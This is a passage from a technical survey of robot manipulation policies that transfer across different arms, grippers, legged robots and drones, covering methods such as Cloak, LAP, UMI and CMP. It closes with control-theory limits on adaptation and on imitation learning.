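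On five unfamiliar simulated arms, the policy's success rate averaged 80.2 per cent and ranged from 71 to 87 per cent. The best earlier method scored 33.0 per cent and π0.5 scored zero. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 21 of 24 trials. Giving a network the object positions alone wasn't enough. When objects swapped places, other networks with the same inputs succeeded in less than 30 per cent of attempts, compared with 74.7 per cent for Magassouba's design.

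The comparison with π0.5 is uneven, because π0.5 has to find the objects in camera images, while Magassouba's perception software used a 3D model of each object. Magassouba's system would need such models to work in an ordinary kitchen. Still, the result weakens the case for describing the arm to the policy, at least where the arms can all use the same grasps. The five arms must have been able to use most of the grasps learned on the training arm, or the scores would have been much lower.

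OmniAct's approach should work better where that isn't possible. Magassouba's policy chooses the gripper's angle from the object and the demonstrations, without information about the arm's reach. If the demonstrations showed only grasps from above, the policy would keep attempting them on an object 65 cm from the short arm in the worked example, and the arm would stop 7 cm short.

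## Policies that are not shown the body: Cloak and LAP

Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collection, pooled recordings from a few dozen types of robot so that one policy could learn to control many arms. It now serves mainly as training data for newer policies. *Mirage* (Chen, Hari and colleagues, 2024) kept a policy trained on only one arm and painted that arm over the new one in the camera images at every step. Among newer methods, Cloak hides the real gripper from the policy without painting in a substitute, and LAP trains the policy on descriptions of movement that leave out the joints.

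An intermediate method, *SHADOW* (2025), covers the robot with the combined silhouettes of the old robot and the new one, so engineers have to choose the new robot before training. *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) removes that requirement.

### A mask over the gripper

The gripper always fills much of a wrist camera's image, so a policy trained with one gripper can come to depend on that gripper's appearance. Piseno and colleagues fine-tuned the VLA π0.5 on about 70,000 DROID recordings, all from a Franka arm with the same two-jaw gripper, and hid the gripper from the wrist view throughout.

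Cloak calculates the mask from the robot's geometry and needs no image recognition. The robot's description file contains a 3D mesh of each part, and the joint readings determine where each part is. A point v on a part then appears in the image at

pixel = K · T(camera)⁻¹ · T(part) · v

after division by its distance from the camera. The two T matrices give the position and orientation of the camera and the part, and K describes the lens. Filling in the resulting outline gives the mask.

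The policy's image encoder divides the picture into 256 square patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. In each mixture, patch j has a weight proportional to exp(s(j) + A(j)), where s(j) is a learned relevance score. If the mask covers more than half the patch, Cloak sets A(j) to minus infinity, which makes the patch's weight zero. Otherwise, it sets A(j) to zero, which leaves the relevance score unchanged.

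If the mask always had the same outline, the policy would come to rely on that outline. During training, the software therefore adds one or two rounded bars to the outline and cuts one or two discs out of it. The cuts would expose the gripper, so the software first covers it with a shifted copy of the same image. On a new robot, it draws the plain outline of the new gripper.

The policy's inputs and outputs are still the joint angles of a Franka. To run it on another robot, the software calculates where that robot's two fingertips are (forward kinematics, FK), then finds the Franka joint angles that would put its fingertips in the same places (inverse kinematics, IK):

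q(Franka) = IK(FK(q(new robot)))

It applies the same conversion in reverse to the policy's commands. On a five-fingered hand, the thumb and middle finger stand in for the two jaws, and the gripper command moves the whole hand between preset open and closed shapes.

### A new gripper, a new arm and a five-fingered hand

Piseno and colleagues tested the policy on three unfamiliar bodies: the UMI gripper and the Sharpa hand, both on a Franka arm, and a YAM arm with its own gripper. Each policy had 48 trials per body, split equally among placing objects in containers, taking them out, moving them next to other objects, and folding or unfolding towels. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot completed the whole task.

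| Policy | Original gripper | UMI gripper | YAM arm and gripper | Sharpa hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloak | 75.0 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 |
| Cloak without varied masks | 70.8 | 62.5 | 58.3 | 39.6 |
| Cloak with the new body's outline in training | 64.6 | 64.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| π0.5, no mask | 77.1 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 16.7 |
| LAP | 75.0 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 31.2 |

On the hand, the mask raised the number of successes from 8 to 30. The unmasked π0.5 used the same fingertip conversion, so this is good evidence that the mask itself helps. On the original gripper, Cloak had one success fewer than the unmasked policy. Assuming independent trials, that difference is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way, so the mask could still moderately reduce the success rate there.

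The paper's main results are progress scores, which give partial credit and make the gap between Cloak and the unmasked policy look smaller than it does when only completed tasks are counted. On the robot hand, the unmasked policy scored two-thirds as much as Cloak (54.4 against 81.8) but completed only about a quarter as many tasks.

Varying the mask mattered most on the hand, where it raised successes from 19 to 30 (p ≈ 0.04). On the UMI gripper the difference was only three successes, which could easily be chance. The version modelled on *SHADOW* did worse than Cloak on the hand, even though it was trained with each new body's outline. Piseno and colleagues attribute Cloak's lead on the new bodies to the range of outlines used in its training.

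Removing the wrist camera is a simpler way to hide the gripper, but it also removes that camera's view of the object. A version of π0.5 with only the external camera had progress scores of 36.5 on the original gripper and 37.8 on the hand. Its score did not drop on the hand because it was already low on the original gripper.

The test with the five-fingered hand was easier than it sounds, because it mainly changed the gripper's appearance. The team built a camera mount that put the fingers in roughly the same part of the image as the original gripper, so the viewpoint changed little. The hand only opened and closed like a pair of jaws, so the policy didn't need a new way of grasping.

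### Motions written as sentences

LAP changes what the vision-language model learns to predict, without altering the images. The model has trained on text and pictures but not on motor commands. In many VLAs, it learns to predict actions as arbitrary symbols, and *LAP* argues that this damages the general visual and language abilities a policy needs on a new robot.

LAP instead turns each recorded movement into a short phrase, such as "move left 4 cm, tilt forward 10 degrees, open gripper". A fixed rule adds up the gripper's movement over 16 steps, rounds it to whole centimetres and degrees, and fills in a template, so nobody has to write the labels. Half the phrases give directions relative to the robot's base and half relative to the gripper, and the prompt specifies which. Any arm that moved its gripper the same way would get the same phrase.

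Generating text at every step would be too slow for control. A smaller network, the action expert, therefore learns to output the gripper's movements directly, using flow matching as OmniAct does. The total training loss is

L = L(movement) + 0.8 · L(phrase)

During training, the movement loss doesn't update the vision-language model, which learns only from the phrases. On the robot, the system runs without generating the phrases, and the action expert uses the model's internal activations to produce commands 25 times a second on one consumer graphics card.

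### LAP's tests on three robots

The team tested its three-billion-parameter model, LAP-3B, on a Franka with an unfamiliar gripper and wrist camera, a six-joint YAM and a seven-joint Kinova. Each robot attempted two tasks 20 times each, making 120 trials in total. Average success was over 50 per cent, about twice that of the best alternative. *LAP* gives a number only for the average and shows each robot's results in a chart. With 40 trials per robot, a rate near 50 per cent would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. The modified Franka was only partly new to the model, because Franka recordings from DROID made up 85 per cent of the training mixture.

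To isolate the effect of the phrases, the team trained other versions with the same architecture and data:

- One version learned compressed action codes, as π0.5 does. It was smoother than the next version but often too imprecise to grasp objects.
- Another gave the vision-language model no action training at all. On the YAM, it often grabbed the tissue box instead of a tissue.
- A third wrote the actions as strings of digits and ended up barely moving.

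On the familiar DROID robot, LAP-3B beat the first two versions by about 15 points. On the unfamiliar robots, it beat the best alternative by roughly 30 points. About half of that lead therefore existed without any change of body, and the rest is the better evidence that phrases help with transfer. LAP-3B's error in predicting recorded actions on unfamiliar robots was only 10 per cent lower than that of the version with action codes (0.151 against 0.168), so prediction error was a poor guide to how much better LAP-3B would be at controlling the robots.

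The publicly released models, including the DROID version of π0.5, never succeeded on the unfamiliar robots. Much of this failure probably came from the format of their commands. In the Cloak tests, π0.5 without a mask completed 44 per cent of its trials on a YAM once the software converted its joint angles. The tasks and set-ups differed, but the result suggests that a model can score zero more because its commands were not converted than because it lacks skill. The versions that the LAP team trained are a fairer comparison.

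LAP-3B did less well in other groups' tests. Piseno and colleagues measured success rates of about 30 per cent on each of three unfamiliar bodies. LAP's code for other robots was not public, so they had to write some of the control software themselves, which may have lowered these scores. *OmniAct* reports 0 successes in 20 trials on the OpenYAM, where LAP-3B struggled to pick up the object.

Cloak attributes LAP-3B's failures, such as closing the gripper on empty air, to the unfamiliar gripper in the wrist view. This is plausible for the YAM, because LAP's own tests used a YAM with only an external camera, so no close-up of an unfamiliar gripper could mislead the policy.

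### When information about the body helps

Neither Cloak nor LAP hides the body completely. Cloak leaves the external camera's images unmasked, and LAP doesn't mask any images. But Cloak's fine-tuning data came from one arm and LAP's mostly from one type of arm, so neither policy could learn much about how its actions should change for a different arm.

*Deleting Body Information from the Action Interface Causes Zero-Shot Transfer* (2026) more directly tests the effect of hiding the body, using five training arms and five held-out arms while controlling for appearance. A policy whose actions described only the end effector transferred to the new arms. Transfer collapsed when the experimenters added back more than a certain amount of body information, and giving the policy the robot's identity harmed transfer.

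This seems to contradict OmniAct, where a description of the arm helped. The number of training bodies may explain the difference, as it may for *H-Zero* and GENBOT-1K. With only five arms, a policy could use the information just to tell them apart.

*SkelWAM* (2026) is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Its policy was trained only on Franka data and receives images with a drawn skeleton of the robot. Without the skeleton, its success on other robots fell to zero. However, removing the skeleton probably also put the unfamiliar robot's real appearance back into the image. If so, the test both removed useful information and restored a misleading cue.

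### What a policy can't do without it

If two arms give a policy the same inputs, it must choose each action with the same probability on both. Suppose one arm can grasp an object only from the side and the other only from above. A policy that chooses the side grasp with probability p and the top grasp otherwise succeeds with probability p on the first arm and 1 − p on the second. Its average success rate across the two arms is 50 per cent whatever p is, while a policy given a description of the arm could succeed on both. Retrying would help only if the policy varied its grasp and the first attempt did no harm.

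An early experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that changing only the arm can greatly reduce a policy's success. They gave a simulated policy the exact positions of the objects and the gripper instead of images, and mounted the Franka's gripper on other arms. Lifting a block succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time on every arm. A more precise insertion task succeeded 81 per cent of the time on the Franka and 83 per cent on the Sawyer, but 34 per cent on the Kinova Gen3 and 21 per cent on the Jaco. The remaining explanations for those losses are the arm's reach, its joint limits or how accurately it followed commands, since the policy saw no images and the gripper stayed the same.

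Cloak's tests could show little of this drawback, because the team chose tasks that need only two well-placed fingertips. Piseno and colleagues say their method doesn't cover turning an object within the hand or other skills that need richer contact. The inverse kinematics also discourages large changes in the wrist's orientation to keep the arm stable, which suppresses tilting that would suit some tasks. The mask can also hide part of an object close to the fingers. With a 70-degree field of view, for example, one patch covers about 1.3 cm, roughly the width of a marker pen, at a distance of 15 cm.

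Some of LAP's developers have since acknowledged a related limitation. *EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) argues that naming the motion is "insufficient" because the same task may require different motions on different bodies. It also trains the model to predict a short explanation of why the motion suits the objects and points of contact. On 14 simulated two-arm tasks, a LAP policy trained on EgoLAP's robot data succeeded in 7.2 per cent of episodes. Adding the explanations raised this to 18.4 per cent, and adding recordings of people as well raised it to 38.3 per cent. The explanations describe objects and contact, but not how far an arm can reach.

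The policy in *KITE* (2026) is not shown the body. It predicts the intended contact with the object, and a separate kinematic decoder works out how a particular hand should make that contact, so adapting to a new hand is left to the decoder. Replacing the policy's predictions with contacts taken from demonstrations changed success at turning a nut by less than two points on all three hands tested. The policy evidently did not limit performance on that task.

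### What engineers still have to supply

*From Video to Control* (2026), a survey, describes the same trade-off more generally. Policies transfer better when their outputs are less tied to one robot, but they then depend more on accurate perception and on the new robot's ability to carry out the requested motion, and engineers must do much of the work of providing both.

Cloak requires a 3D model of the robot, the wrist camera's exact position, a matching pair of fingertips, the open and closed hand shapes, and suitable inverse kinematics settings. DROID's own camera positions were too inaccurate for the masks, so the team had to re-estimate them for every recording. They adjusted the camera's position until the calculated outline of the gripper matched the dark, nearly unchanging part of the image where the gripper was.

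LAP needs a common set of coordinate directions, the distance between the new fingertips and the old ones, and a controller that turns gripper movements into joint movements, but no mask or 3D model for its images. *Mirage* assumes a controller accurate to within a few millimetres.

Feedback corrects some errors in this set-up but not others. Let x be the distance from the fingertips to an object. Suppose the robot carries out only a fraction c of each commanded movement, and a calibration error shifts the measured distance by δ:

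x(t+1) = x(t) − c·(x(t) + δ)

With c = 0.8 and δ = 0, the distance shrinks by 80 per cent at every step, so a weak controller only slows the arm down. With δ = 1 cm, the fingertips settle 1 cm from the object for any c between 0 and 1. A policy with a clear view of the fingertips might correct this gap, but Cloak's mask hides them in the wrist view, so an accurate measurement matters more.

*AIRoA-0* (2026) learns from hand-held recordings and avoids much of this work by mounting the same gripper and cameras on four different robots. Its policy runs on all four without retraining.

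## Manipulation policies carried by a moving base

If a robot carries the same gripper and wrist camera that a person used to record the demonstrations, its policy receives nearly the same images as in training. But a walking robot sways and a hovering drone drifts by several centimetres, whereas the person's hand went where they intended. The demonstrations contain none of this swaying or drifting, so another part of the system usually has to handle it.

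### Demonstrations from a hand-held gripper

*Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced UMI, a way of recording tasks without a robot. A person does the task with a 3D-printed gripper that has a trigger and a wide-angle GoPro camera. Software then works out the gripper's path from the video and the camera's motion sensors, with an average error of about 6 mm. The method has since spread to two-armed systems, many-fingered hands and mobile robots, according to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026).

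The diffusion policy outputs a sequence of future gripper poses (positions and orientations), all relative to the gripper's pose at the start of the sequence, so it needs no coordinates for the room or the robot. On a fixed arm, a policy with this format placed a cup on a saucer in 20 of 20 trials. A policy with actions in the robot's own coordinates succeeded in only 5 of 20, probably because the calibration between the recordings and the robot was inaccurate.

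Cameras, networks and motors also add delays that the recordings do not have. UMI measures these delays, discards actions that are already out of date and sends the rest early. On a fixed arm, the same policy tossed 105 of 120 objects into the right bin with this correction and 69 of 120 without it.

Chi and colleagues say that moving the robot's base during a task does not affect performance as long as the objects stay within reach. They demonstrate this but give no trial count. The claim is plausible for a base that shifts once and then stays put, since the next image shows the new situation, but a base that never stops moving is harder to handle.

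### Three centimetres of sway

Suppose a robot's base sways 3 cm to either side. If s(t) is the base's position in the room and q(t) is the gripper's position relative to the base, then the gripper's position in the room is s(t) + q(t). When the target is fixed in the base frame, the controller keeps q constant, so the gripper sways 3 cm to either side with the base.

If the target is instead fixed in the room at p, the controller has to move the arm against the sway. With a measurement that is τ seconds old, it sets q(t) = p − s(t − τ), and the gripper misses the target by

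s(t) − s(t − τ)

The miss is zero if there is no delay. For a regular sway of f cycles per second and a delay of τ seconds, the largest miss is 6·sin(πfτ) cm. The table gives this value for one sway every two seconds, assuming the arm can reach far enough and move fast enough.

| Age of the measurement | Largest miss (cm) |
|---|---|
| No delay | 0 |
| 20 ms | 0.2 |
| 140 ms | 1.3 |
| 667 ms | 5.2 |
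| No correction | 3.0 |

If the correction is more than a third of a second late, it makes the miss larger than no correction would. Many image-based policies produce a new plan only once or twice a second, so they can't cancel this sway. A faster controller has to do it, and it needs a target that stays fixed in the room.

The plan also has to start from the right place. Nai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Body UMI*, attach each predicted movement to the hand's pose when the camera took the image:

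T(target) = T(hand at the image) · T(predicted movement)

Their policy takes 64 milliseconds to compute a plan. A robot walking at half a metre per second moves about 3 cm in that time, so attaching the plan to the hand's latest pose would shift every target by about 3 cm.

### A gripper on a four-legged robot

*UMI on Legs* (Ha, Gao and colleagues, 2024) puts a UMI policy on a Unitree Go2 with a six-joint arm. The policy outputs a gripper path one to five times a second, and the software converts each path to coordinates fixed in the room. A whole-body controller then sets targets for all 18 joints of the legs and arm 50 times a second. The controller receives no images, only the robot's own state, the desired gripper poses within 60 milliseconds of the present, and the desired pose one second ahead, which gives the legs time to prepare a step.

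The team trained this controller by reinforcement learning in simulation, with gripper paths from human recordings but no simulated objects. The main reward is

exp(−(position error/σ₁ + orientation error/σ₂))

where σ₁ and σ₂ set how much precision training demands. Because both errors are in one exponent, the controller earns little for the right position if the gripper points the wrong way.

Over 500 simulated tosses, the average position error was 2.1 cm and the robot stayed up in 98.4 per cent of runs. Without a preview of the path, the error was 3.0 cm and the robot stayed up in 93.0 per cent of runs. A version trained to follow targets in the body frame had an error of 15.5 cm and never finished a run without a collision, so that error includes robots that were falling. Sway alone would probably have caused a smaller error.

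On the real robot, the team ran each task 20 times with a motion-capture system measuring the robot's position and 20 times with an iPhone mounted on its back. The iPhone's readings were 140 milliseconds late, compared with 8 for motion capture, but the robot succeeded only one fewer time on each task with the iPhone. The delay caused slow, growing oscillations, which the team reduced by retraining the controller to move more smoothly.

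The strongest disturbance came from pushing a 4.5 kg kettlebell across the floor. Training had included random pushes on the robot but no objects to push. As the kettlebell resisted the gripper, the tracking error grew and the controller leaned the robot further forward, which provided extra force. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with motion capture, and in 4 of 5 with a 9 kg kettlebell.

For the cup task, the team reused a policy that Chi and colleagues had trained, unchanged. On a fixed arm in unfamiliar places, it had succeeded in 43 of 60 trials. On the four-legged robot, it succeeded in 17 of 20 with motion capture and 16 of 20 with the iPhone. The places and cups differed, so the higher rate doesn't show that legs helped, but the moving base evidently did little harm on this slow task. Grasping a ball before a toss was less reliable. Small shakes from the controller pushed the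 policy away from its training data, and in the tossing tests the team handed the robot the ball.

### Paths that the body cannot follow

In UMI on Legs, the policy gets no direct information about whether the robot can follow its path. Gupta, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *UMI-on-Air*, add this for a six-rotor drone with a four-joint arm. The drone's controller uses a model of the drone's motion to predict how far it would stray from a proposed path a, and combines the position and orientation errors into a cost L(a). Before each step in which the diffusion policy removes noise, the software shifts the path in the direction that lowers the cost:

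a ← a − λ·ω·∇L(a)

Here λ sets the overall strength, and ω grows as the path becomes less noisy. If the demonstrations contain several ways to do a task, this favours one the drone can follow. The policy needs no retraining. If λ is too large, the path moves away from anything in the demonstrations.

In simulation, Gupta and colleagues ran the same policy on an ideal flying gripper that followed every path exactly, on a fixed arm and on the drone. They also tested the drone with added position noise to match their real drone's average hovering error of about 3 cm. The fixed arm did almost as well as the ideal gripper, but the drone did much worse. The guidance raised the drone's average success by over 9 per cent without the noise and over 20 per cent with it.

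In one simulated task, the drone had to put a 1 cm peg into a 2 cm hole, which leaves half a centimetre on each side. With 3 cm of noise, the drone can do this only when it happens to be in the right place, and the guidance improved the timing of its attempts. The real drone had to put a 2 cm peg into a 4 cm hole. The guided policy succeeded in 5 of 5 trials, while the unguided one dropped the peg or ran out of time.

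*π, But Make It Fly* (2026) also guides a policy while it generates actions. However, it first fine-tunes that policy, the VLA π0, on aerial manipulation data, so the policy's training data already includes flight.

Cheng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMP*, change the command inside the whole-body controller instead. A network compresses the requested path and the robot's state into a code z. Training arranges the codes so that paths the robot can follow safely lie near zero and paths that tend to make it fall lie further out. If a code lies beyond a chosen radius R, the controller shortens it:

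z(safe) = z · min(1, R/|z|)

This single step detects and alters an unsafe path with almost no added computing time. In simulation, a controller of the UMI on Legs type survived 85.3 per cent of runs with targets mostly in front of the robot and 4.7 per cent of runs with targets behind it. CMP survived 94.7 and 46.9 per cent of the same two sets of runs, respectively.

A robot can survive without reaching its target, though. With targets behind the robot, CMP's average position error was 79 cm, so the robot often stayed up without getting near the target. A smaller radius raised survival for these targets to 82.5 per cent but increased the error on ordinary paths from 4.5 to 15.6 cm.

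The hardware results were better. A real Go2 with an arm followed preset paths, with 15 trials per method in each condition. On ordinary paths, the UMI on Legs controller survived 12 trials with an error of 4.9 cm, and CMP survived all 15 with an error of 5.1 cm. On moderately unfamiliar paths, such as reaching sideways, the UMI on Legs controller failed all 15 trials, while CMP survived 14 with an average error of 9.6 cm. That error would often be too large for a grasp, and CMP cannot choose a different approach because it has no information about the task. The drone's guidance can change the approach because it acts while the policy is still choosing the path.

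### Where the transfer comes from

Nai and colleagues control the Unitree G1 humanoid with three layers. A policy trained on 200 hand-held recordings per task outputs hand paths. A second network, trained separately on human motion capture, turns each path into a whole-body movement, and an existing controller carries it out. The table compares the results on real robots.

| Robot | Task | Successes |
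|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Cup on saucer, unfamiliar places | 43/60 |
| Fixed arm | Tossing objects into bins | 105/120 |
| Go2 with arm, iPhone tracking | Cup on saucer, same policy | 16/20 |
| Go2 with arm, iPhone tracking | Tossing a ball | 14/20 |
| Go2 with arm, iPhone tracking | Pushing a 4.5 kg kettlebell | 18/20 |
| Drone with arm | Peg in hole | 5/5 |
| Drone with arm | Peg in hole, unfamiliar place | 4/5 |
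| Drone with arm | Picking a lemon | 4/5 |
| Drone with arm | Screwing in a light bulb | 3/3 |
| G1 humanoid | Closing a drawer | 9/10 |
| G1 humanoid | Moving a bottle between shelves | 8/10 |
| G1 humanoid | Tossing a ball | 3/10 |
| G1 humanoid | Walking to a table and moving a bottle | 4/10 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the robots, and three successes in three trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 per cent. The drone also relied on motion capture for its position, so those results are weak evidence of how it would perform outdoors.

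The policy has to recognise the objects and choose what to do with them. When Chi and colleagues trained a policy only on recordings from their laboratory, it failed all 20 cup trials on a fixed arm in unfamiliar places. A better tracking controller could not have helped, because the arm did not move towards the cup.

Transfer to the moving body comes mostly from the controller. UMI-on-Air shows this most clearly by comparing the drone with an ideal gripper. Both used the same policy, and the drone did worse because it could not follow the path. The cup policy needed no training on the four-legged robot, but the robot's whole-body controller was trained for that robot, so Ha and colleagues apply "zero-shot" only to the policy. In *SEEC* (2025), a humanoid's arm controller learned to cancel disturbances from walking, and it kept its performance when the team switched to a different walking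 controller.

The policy and the controller both contribute to some failures. When Ha and colleagues replaced the policy's toss with a calibrated recording, success rose by 10 percentage points, or about two throws in 20. The policy's path probably caused those misses, and the controller or the difficulty of the throw probably caused the rest. On the humanoid, tracking errors while walking gave the policy unfamiliar views, and the errors compounded. A controller can limit this only by keeping the hand close enough to the planned path that the images stay familiar.

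### Moved and moving cameras

A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its images suit actions relative to the gripper. A camera on a stand or on another part of the robot does not have this advantage. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) points out that if actions are in the robot's base frame, moving the camera changes the image but not the correct action. If actions are in the camera's frame, the correct action changes too, and the software must convert it:

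Δp(robot) = R · Δp(camera)

where R is the camera's orientation relative to the robot.

The policy in *From Fixed to Free Cameras* predicts both the movement in the camera's frame and R. The team trained two VLAs, π0 and GR00T N1.7, with and without this method, on images from five fixed cameras. They then swung each of three test cameras around a real Franka arm. Each figure is the success rate over 300 episodes.

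| Policy | Not moved | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 16.0 |
| π0, camera-frame actions | 79.0 | 68.0 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 14.7 |
| GR00T N1.7, camera-frame actions | 80.7 | 72.3 | 53.0 | 33.0 |

Camera-frame actions helped at every angle, but they already gave a 16-point lead when the camera had not moved. At 15 degrees, all four policies lost most of their successes, and the lead was 13 points for π0 and 18 for GR00T, so most of the benefit was present before the camera moved.

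At 15 degrees, the estimate of R was off by 9.4 degrees on average, which would put a 10 cm movement about 1.6 cm off course. The controller can correct an error of that size using new images. The main problem was apparently that the scene looked different, because in simulation, supplying the true camera orientation raised success on new views only from 51.4 to 52.3 per cent with closely spaced training cameras, and from 21.2 to 26.3 per cent with widely spaced ones.

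*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tackles this problem in training by rendering the same simulated moment from two cameras and penalising the policy if its predicted actions differ. The policy also improved at camera positions outside the range covered by the pairs, especially when the camera moved sideways around the scene. When the team shuffled the pairs so that the images no longer matched, success fell to 25.8 per cent.

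These tests all used cameras that stayed still during each run, so they provide little evidence about moving cameras. A tracking controller can't fix failures caused by a new viewpoint, because it would accurately follow a path that the policy misjudged from the image.

### A hundred thousand hours of hand-held data

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) applies the UMI approach on a much larger scale. The VLA first trained on over 100,000 hours of hand-held recordings from homes, shops, factories and outdoors. It then trained on about 10,000 further hours, of which over 7,200 came from the company's own two-armed and mobile robots. That robot data made up 85 per cent of the samples at this stage.

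To isolate the effect of the hand-held data, the team varied its amount up to 20,000 hours and gave every model the same second stage. Average success on four household tasks in unfamiliar homes was 26 per cent with no hand-held data, 53 per cent with 2,500 hours and 75 per cent with 20,000 hours. The robot data had included these tasks. The hand-held data clearly helped, but every model also had the robot data, so the comparison doesn't show how well hand-held data would work alone.

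The project page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026) calls one purpose of the second stage "embodiment alignment". Arm movements have the same format in both kinds of data, relative to the gripper. But the model also outputs the speed of a mobile robot's base and the movement of its waist, which a hand-held gripper doesn't record. UMI on Legs avoids this gap by leaving the legs to a controller trained in simulation, whereas Xiaomi's model has to learn the base commands from robot data.

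The model needed further robot demonstrations for a new task. With an average of under 10 hours of demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 30 of 40 trials across four tasks, compared with 16 of 40 for π0.5 with the same data. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) reports that sufficiently accurate hand-held recordings can replace robot demonstrations at this last stage, so the need for robot data may depend partly on how accurate the hand-held recordings are.

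## How much robustness closed-loop control allows

Feedback can compensate for large changes in a robot's body. The leaning robot, for example, stayed up with a fifth of the motor strength it was designed for. But some changes make a given kind of controller fail however well it is trained. The limits come partly from physics and partly from the controller's memory and how it was trained.

### A motor that pushes the wrong way

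If a technician reconnects a motor with its wires swapped, every command pushes the robot in the opposite direction. In the model x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + b·u(t), this changes b from 1 to −1. A memoryless controller u = −k·x keeps the robot up only if 1.1 − b·k lies between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0.1 and 2.1 when b = 1, and between −2.1 and −0.1 when b = −1. These ranges don't overlap, so domain randomisation over both robots cannot produce a value of k that works for both.

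A controller with memory can work out b from a single step. If the robot starts with a lean of 1 degree and the controller assumes that b is 1, it commands −0.6. On the reversed robot the lean grows to 1.7 degrees, which implies b = (1.7 − 1.1)/(−0.6) = −1. The controller then commands +1.02, and the lean halves to 0.85. But if any lean above 1.5 degrees is a fall, the robot falls before the controller can use what it has learned. The controller then needs a second attempt with its memory intact, just as LocoFormer kept its memory of earlier attempts before succeeding on its third trial.

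A smaller first command would avoid this fall. With a command of −0.1, the lean on the reversed robot reaches only 1.2 degrees, and the controller can still work out b. But the estimate is less accurate, because an error e in reading the new lean shifts the estimate of b by e/|u|. A reading error of 0.05 degrees shifts it by 0.08 after a command of −0.6 and by 0.5 after a command of −0.1. If any lean above 1.05 degrees were a fall, no first command would prevent a fall on both robots, because the lean grows to 1.1 degrees with no command, and any command that reduces it on one robot increases it on the other.

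The argument about k assumes that the command is a fixed multiple of the lean. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes alternatives to a fixed multiple for a closely related problem, where the unknown sign is in the robot's own motion rather than its motor. One of them needs no memory. Applied to the leaning robot, it picks u = 1.1·x or u = −1.1·x at random at every step. A right guess brings the lean to zero, and a wrong one multiplies it by 2.2. If the robot starts at 1 degree and falls at 20 degrees, it falls only when the first four guesses are all wrong, which happens one time in 16.

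### How long the robot has to adapt

A pole hinged at its base, with its weight at the top, is a simple model of a robot balancing on one point. For small leans, a pole released from rest at an angle θ₀ follows

θ(t) = θ₀·cosh(λt), with λ = √(g/L)

where L is its length and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A 1 m pole released at 1 degree reaches 20 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. Starting at half a degree adds only 0.22 seconds.

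| Time without useful control | Lean of a 1 m pole | Lean of a 0.3 m pole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 1.2° | 1.7° |
| 0.4 s | 1.9° | 5.0° |
| 0.5 s | 2.5° | 8.8° |
| 1.0 s | 11.5° | past 20° |
| Time to reach 20° | 1.18 s | 0.64 s |

RMA's half-second history fits within these times, but LocoFormer took longer, 2 to 3 seconds, to walk again with a locked knee. The robot had that long only because the policy's first reactions kept it upright on its other three legs. An adaptive policy must therefore behave tolerably on an unfamiliar body from the first step, as well as estimate that body's properties quickly. A reversed motor leaves even less time than the table shows, because the controller pushes the pole over faster than gravity alone would.

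### What the remaining motors can do

The motors' maximum force limits what any policy can correct. Suppose the leaning robot's command cannot exceed U in size. The lean grows by 0.1·|x| per step, and the motor can remove at most |b|·U, so any lean beyond 10·|b|·U keeps growing whatever the policy does. If |b|·U is 1 degree, the limit is 10 degrees. Halving the motor's strength lowers the limit to 5 degrees and leaves less time to adapt, because an uncorrected lean that starts at 1 degree stays below 10 degrees for 24 steps but below 5 degrees for only 16.

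For the pole, speed matters as well as angle. A controller can save it only if

θ + (rate of change of θ)/λ

is smaller than the largest lean that the motor could hold still. This sum grows as θ₀·e^(λt) for a pole released from rest. If the motor can hold 10 degrees, a 1 m pole released at 1 degree is beyond saving after 0.74 seconds, when it has leaned only 5 degrees. The 1.2 seconds it takes to reach 20 degrees therefore overstates the time available.

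Humanoid researchers use the same sum, written in terms of the position of the body's centre of mass, and call it the divergent component of motion. In a simulation in *AnSER* (2026), a push of 100 newtons for a tenth of a second shifted it by 5.5 cm while the robot had both feet on the ground. The ankles alone could not counter larger pushes. A step moves the point of support, so a humanoid that can step survives pushes that would topple it if it kept its feet in place, provided the stepping leg works.

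Closed-loop control can't compensate for every loss of actuation. The Crazyflie quadrotor that RAPTOR flew has a maximum thrust of 1.75 times its weight. Any two of its four motors can lift only 0.875 of its weight, so no policy can make it hover on two motors.

### How imitation errors build up

A policy that learns by imitation can also fail on a body with plenty of time and force to spare. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, and the task lasts T steps. A mistake can happen at any of T steps and, through compounding error, spoil up to T steps, so if each bad step costs at most 1, the expected extra cost is at most

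T²·ε

For a task of 500 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the quadratic bound on a learned controller's extra loss, relative to the expert it imitates, is 25. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the bound would be 0.05. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the loss does grow quadratically on some problems, so a better proof could not remove this growth from the bound.

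Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. A new policy trains on all the data so far, and the process returns to step 2.

The extra cost then grows as u·T·ε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error that the best available policy makes in the situations the learners reach, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. RMA and RAPTOR train in much this way, with a simulator or a teacher network in place of the expert.

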